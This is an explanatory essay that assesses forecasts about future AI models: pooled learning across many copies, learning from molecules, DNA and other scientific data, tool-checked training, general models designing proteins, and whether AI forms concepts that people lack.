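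In a reply below the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt saw the difference between models and people as one of degree. He said models are worse than people at judging whether their work went well and learn less from each attempt, but are improving at both. He agreed that pooled learning could lead quickly to superintelligence, unless learning efficiently from each experience took a lot of computation.

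Patel (2025) later raised a problem with his own argument in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, where he expected diminishing returns as the number of copies grew. The first thousand copies working as consultants would each learn a lot, the next thousand would learn less, and the millionth might see nothing important that the others had missed. He suggested that total learning might follow a power law, growing as the number of copies raised to some fixed power.

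He didn't say what the power might be, and Steinhardt's estimate depends heavily on it. If learning grew in proportion to the number of copies, a million copies would learn 2,740 years' worth in a day. With a power of 0.8, they would learn 173 years' worth, and with a power of 0.5, only 2.7. This loss adds to the one from large batches, because it would occur even if the server combined every update perfectly. The more the copies' experiences overlap, the larger the loss. A million chats about homework and recipes would overlap far more than a million different jobs, so the loss would be smaller in Patel's version of the claim than in Steinhardt's ChatGPT example.

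In December 2025, Patel didn't expect the first company with continual learning to pull far ahead of the rest, because progress would be gradual and competitors would copy it. By August 2026 he gave more weight to the advantages of being ahead, because the best model would attract the most demanding work and improve further by doing it. He expected this to push companies to release their strongest models earlier. Anthropic had used its Mythos model internally for about four months before releasing it in June 2026, and in such a race it would lose four months of experience by waiting that long.

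He also predicted that models would become more varied as they learned from different work, which conflicts with Steinhardt's assumption that every copy has the same weights. A separate version for each customer could learn that customer's business, but the developer can run it efficiently only if thousands of requests use it at once. Patel estimates that serving a single user with personal weights might take more than a hundred times as much computation per request. Large organisations could therefore afford their own versions, while individuals would probably share a common one. Patel expects developers to find a way to pool the separate versions eventually. Until they do, what a model learns at a large company would stay in that company's version.

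## What would tools, molecules and other unfamiliar data add?

Most of the experience discussed so far is conversation and code. Steinhardt's fifth forecast was that GPT2030 would also learn from other kinds of data. He suggested molecular structures, network traffic, astronomical images, low-level machine code and brain scans as possibilities. He also expected models to use tools widely, for example to run code, operate other software and make purchases.

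Steinhardt expected more modalities for two reasons. Pairing language with data such as proteins is economically useful, because users can then ask for explanations and edit a design in words. Developers were also running out of text and would look for other large sources of data.

No person learns directly from raw DNA sequences or network packets. Steinhardt inferred that a model that learned from such data might form concepts people don't have. It might understand stars and genes much better than we do and still struggle with simple physical tasks. He named designing new proteins as an ability that could surprise us.

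### Tools that check the work

Tools matter for parallel learning because some of them give feedback automatically. A copy can run a program it wrote against tests, or submit a proof to a checker that accepts it only if every step follows. Nobody has to rate the results, so a million copies can get feedback about as fast as they work.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek used this kind of feedback to train its R1 models, which it released in January 2025. The model makes several attempts at each mathematics or programming problem, and a program scores the answers. The training method then compares each attempt with the rest of the group:

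advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are right and score 1, while the others score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The weight update makes the right attempts more likely. This kind of training raised the score of R1-Zero, the first version, from 15.6 to 71.0 percent on a difficult American school mathematics competition. If all 16 attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. More copies help here, because one success among a million attempts is enough to start learning.

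A proof checker can give more detailed feedback than a final score. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step and show what remains to be proved. It practised on about 80 million problems and solved three of the six at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

Steinhardt thought models could practise hacking in the same way, by attacking open-source software on their own machines, since it is easy to check whether an attack worked. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The scores show that models have become very good at this task, but they don't show how the models learned it.

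Physical machines give much slower feedback than digital tools. Steinhardt expected models to master them later, because physical data is expensive to collect and evolution has made people good at handling objects, so human performance is hard to match. He gave a 40 percent chance that a general-purpose model in 2030 could assemble a scale-replica Ferrari without help.

Robots gather experience in real time, and somebody has to build and repair them. In November 2025 the robotics company Generalist AI announced that its GEN-0 model had trained on 270,000 hours of object handling, or about 31 years, and that the company was adding 10,000 hours a week. This adds 0.16 years of experience a day, about one fifteen-thousandth of the rate Steinhardt forecast for GPT2030's copies. Robots can practise faster in simulation, but they may learn to rely on errors in how the simulator models friction or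 soft materials.

### How much data the sciences have

Steinhardt named astronomy and genomics among the largest existing sources of data. He expected astronomy to reach exabytes (millions of terabytes) a day soon and put genomics at around 0.1 exabytes a day.

Both figures are in line with the projections for 2025 that Zachary Stephens and colleagues published in *Big Data: Astronomical or Genomical?* (2015). They expected telescopes to produce 25 zettabytes of raw signal a year, or 68 exabytes a day. They expected genomics to need 2 to 40 exabytes of new storage a year, or at most 0.11 exabytes a day.

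However, they expected astronomers to keep only about one exabyte a year. Radio telescopes combine and average their signals almost immediately, and the raw signals are too large to store. The Rubin Observatory in Chile, which photographs the whole southern sky every few nights, records about 20 terabytes a night. At that rate, it would need 137 years to collect one exabyte.

Developers train models on far less data than scientists store. The Arc Institute and its partners trained Evo 2, a DNA model, on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. Since DNA has four letters, each takes two bits, and the whole collection would fit into 2.3 terabytes. Steinhardt's figure for one day of genomics data is 43,000 times as large.

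Bytes are a poor measure of what a model can learn, because much of this data is repetition or noise. A sequencing machine typically reads each part of a person's genome about 30 times to catch errors, which produces around 100 gigabytes. One copy of the genome takes less than a gigabyte, and two people differ at only about one letter in a thousand, so a second person's genome adds only a few megabytes of new information. Random noise in a telescope's signal is even less useful, because it takes up just as much space but a model can't learn to predict it. If bytes were a fair measure, one exabyte of raw signal would be worth about 17,000 times the text used to train Meta's Llama 3, which was around 15 trillion tokens, or 60 terabytes.

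Steinhardt was right that text is limited. In a 2024 update of the forecast he used, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated that there were about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text and that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. But developers have other ways to make up the shortage, including model-written text and practice on problems that a program can check. These are more closely related to the skills their customers pay for than unfamiliar data such as star catalogues.

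### Which kinds of data have reached general models

General models have gone furthest with molecules. Intern-S1, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory released in 2025, handles text and images and has special ways of reading molecular formulas and protein sequences. Its developers trained it further on 5 trillion tokens, about half of them scientific.

*AMix-2* (2026), from the same laboratory and Tsinghua University, is closer still to Steinhardt's prediction. It represents proteins and ordinary language in a shared set of tokens, so a single model can answer questions about proteins and design new ones. The model writes in blocks and can revise any part of a block before starting the next. This probably suits proteins better than writing from left to right, because parts far apart in the chain often touch once the protein folds.

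Other developers connect a language model to a specialist model. Arc Institute's *BioReason-Pro* feeds the output of ESM3, a model trained on protein sequences, structures and functions, into the language model Qwen3, so Qwen3 doesn't have to learn protein biology from scratch. Arc Institute says the system explains step by step why a protein is likely to have a certain function, so researchers can question the reasoning before they pay for an experiment. Basecamp Research (2026) offers its EDEN models, which design antibiotics and pick vaccine targets, through Anthropic's Claude. These systems confirm Steinhardt's economic reason. They also give users much of the benefit without anyone having to train a general model on the data.

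For the other kinds of data, the best-documented examples are specialists:

- **DNA:** Evo 2 predicts the next letter in genomes from all forms of life.
- **Machine code:** Meta's LLM Compiler (2024) is a version of its Code Llama model with further training on 546 billion tokens of assembly and compiler code. General models also meet some assembly code on the web.
- **Network traffic:** ET-BERT (2022) learns from encrypted packets and identifies which application or service sent them.
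- **Astronomical data:** AION-1 (2025) combines images, spectra and other measurements from more than 200 million observations of stars, galaxies and quasars.
- **Brain scans:** BrainLM (2023) learned from 6,700 hours of recordings of brain activity.

General models can process a picture of a galaxy or a brain scan like any other photograph, but a picture leaves out most of the measurements. The largest developers don't publish full lists of their training data, so their models may have learned from more of this kind of data than outsiders know. In biology, at least, *The DNA Whisperers* (2026), a blog post about a review of the field, still describes the models as "impressive but fragmented".

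### GPT-6 and protein design

Steinhardt's example has already happened. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, from November 24, 2026, describes general-purpose models that design proteins through reasoning and code.

In the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 designed minibinders, which are small proteins meant to stick to a chosen target. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how the model approached a target called IL-7Rα. It first proposed how the minibinder and IL-7Rα might touch. It then wrote and ran code to look for shapes and amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) that would support that contact.

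According to *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (Faisal, 2026), the specialist model SolubleMPNN then chose the amino-acid sequences for GPT-6.2's shapes, and two other specialist models, Boltz-2 and ESMFold2, filtered out weak candidates. The company Onava made and tested 322 of the resulting designs, and 35 bound their targets. Every target had at least one hit, but 18 of the 35 were against IL-17A and only one was against TrkA.

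Three other campaigns put this in context. RFdiffusion is a specialist model that generates protein shapes, and 凤凰网 gives the hit rate from its original paper. Biohub, a research organisation, used its specialist model ESMFold2 to design binders. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, Claude chose where on each target to bind and ran open-source specialist models to produce the designs. Adaptyv Bio, one of two outside laboratories that tested the designs, found that Claude's hit rates were higher than those in Adaptyv's competitions for human designers.

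| What designed the shapes | Targets | Share of designs that bound |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2, through reasoning and code | 5 | 10.9% |
| RFdiffusion | 5 | 19% |
| Specialist models run by Claude | 15 | 26.8% |
| ESMFold2 | 5 | 36–88%, depending on the target |

The targets differ, and some are much harder than others. The fairest comparison is with RFdiffusion, because its designers also relied on separate models to choose sequences and filter candidates. Both campaigns targeted PD-L1, IL-7Rα and TrkA, and GPT-6.2 had nine hits against those three. If OpenAI divided its 322 designs evenly among the five targets, that is a hit rate of about 5 percent, so its overall rate of 10.9 percent may understate how far GPT-6.2 was behind.

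GPT-6 did better at writing new sequences for known structures. According to Faisal, 85 percent of the designs for one target bound, and 62 percent for another. When the models redesigned parts of existing antibodies, 128 of 182 variants in one set and 179 of 272 in another still bound. Results on computer benchmarks were mixed:

- On MotifBench, which asks for a protein built around a given structural feature, OpenAI's newest internal model succeeded with 43.7 percent of its designs and RFdiffusion with 27.8 percent. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion.
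- On PoseBusters, which tests how a small molecule fits into a protein, GPT-6.2 scored 93 percent and the specialist DiffDock-L 50 percent.
- In predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence, OpenAI's best internal model scored 0.38 out of 1 and ESMFold2 scored 0.93.

OpenAI acknowledges that the models may have memorised some of the benchmark structures, because they were public.

The poor structure predictions suggest that GPT-6 didn't get its ability the way Steinhardt described. A model with an intuitive grasp of proteins should be good at predicting how they fold, and that was GPT-6's weakest area. らぼまる's *OpenAI、GPT-6が専用モデルなしでタンパク質構造と配列を設計できると発表* (2026), a Japanese news page, quotes OpenAI as saying that the written reasoning and code suggest the models draw on mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. GPT-6 may also have seen many protein sequences and structures in training,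 since public databases store them as text files. But the result fits Steinhardt's forecasts about coding and tools better than his forecast about new modalities.

OpenAI had earlier tried something closer to Steinhardt's route. It took a smaller version of GPT-4o and trained it mostly on protein sequences, along with biological text and structures, to make a specialist model called GPT-4b micro. OpenAI found that larger versions trained on more data improved predictably, as language models do. It also warned that computer benchmarks for protein models often have limited value, because a better score may not mean a more useful protein.

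A million copies learning in parallel could design proteins and have a structure predictor score them, but they might only learn what the predictor scores highly. Laboratory tests are more reliable but give much less feedback. If each test shows only whether a design bound, 322 tests with an 11 percent hit rate yield about 160 bits, or 20 bytes.

### Does one kind of data help with another?

Tan Zhi-Xuan, an AI researcher who criticised Steinhardt's forecast on Twitter, agreed that developers were already training models on more modalities. Tan expected this to make it possible to automate more tasks, but saw no reason to expect a "synergistic increase in capabilities". Tan also found Google's PaLM-E underwhelming.

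PaLM-E (2023) combined language, images and robot sensor data in one model. Its developers found that adding general language and image data made it better at robot tasks than training on robot data alone. The combined training made the model worse at generating language, but much less so in larger versions. The smallest version, with 12 billion weights, lost 87 percent of its language generation performance, while the largest, with 562 billion, lost 4 percent.

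Armen Aghajanyan and colleagues studied this trade-off in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (2023). They trained models on seven kinds of data, including text, code, speech, images and molecules, both separately and in pairs. They fitted this rule for a pair:

loss on the mixture = average of the two separate losses − C + A / Nᵅ + B / Dᵝ

C is the most that the two kinds of data can help each other. The last two terms measure how much the two kinds compete for the network's capacity, and both terms shrink as the number of weights N and the number of tokens D grow. Mixing helps once the sum of these terms is smaller than C. The researchers used this rule to predict that mixing speech and text would start to help at a little under 30 billion weights. They then trained a model with 30 billion, and it did better than separate models for speech and text.

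In *To Code, or Not To Code?* (2024), Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues found that adding code to the training text also improved scores on reasoning in plain language, by up to 8.2 percent relative to text alone.

Tan's doubt was therefore too strong as a general claim, although the gains are modest. Speech and code are also things people make and describe in words, so they overlap with text much more than network packets or the spectra of galaxies do. Under Aghajanyan and colleagues' rule, C can be close to zero for a pair with little in common, and such a pair would gain almost nothing from sharing a model, whatever its size.

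### Concepts that people don't have

Chess provides some evidence for Steinhardt's claim about new concepts. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without any human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023, published in *PNAS* in 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero for concepts that human players lacked.

The researchers treated a concept as a direction in AlphaZero's internal activity that separates its preferred line of play from worse alternatives. They kept only concepts that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games, and that another network could learn from example positions. Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's choices, and tried new positions. All four did better on the new positions than on the first ones.

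This supports the idea that a model can form what Steinhardt calls "concepts that we do not have", and suggests that people can learn at least some of them. But Schut and colleagues had already discarded concepts that another network couldn't learn, so the ones they tested were probably easier to teach than most. With only four players, it is also hard to separate the effect of teaching from that of practice.

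The grandmasters also had an advantage because they already knew the board, the pieces and the aim of the game. Evo 2 is closer to Steinhardt's claim, because nobody learns to read raw DNA as a child learns to see. Its developers found patterns in its internal activity that correspond to the boundaries of coding regions in genes, structural features of proteins, and viral DNA in bacterial genomes. The model had learned these from unlabelled DNA alone. Biologists already knew about all of these features, but the developers identified the patterns by comparing them with existing annotations, which favours familiar concepts. A pattern that matches no annotation could be a new concept or a quirk of the model, and biologists would need experiments to find out which.
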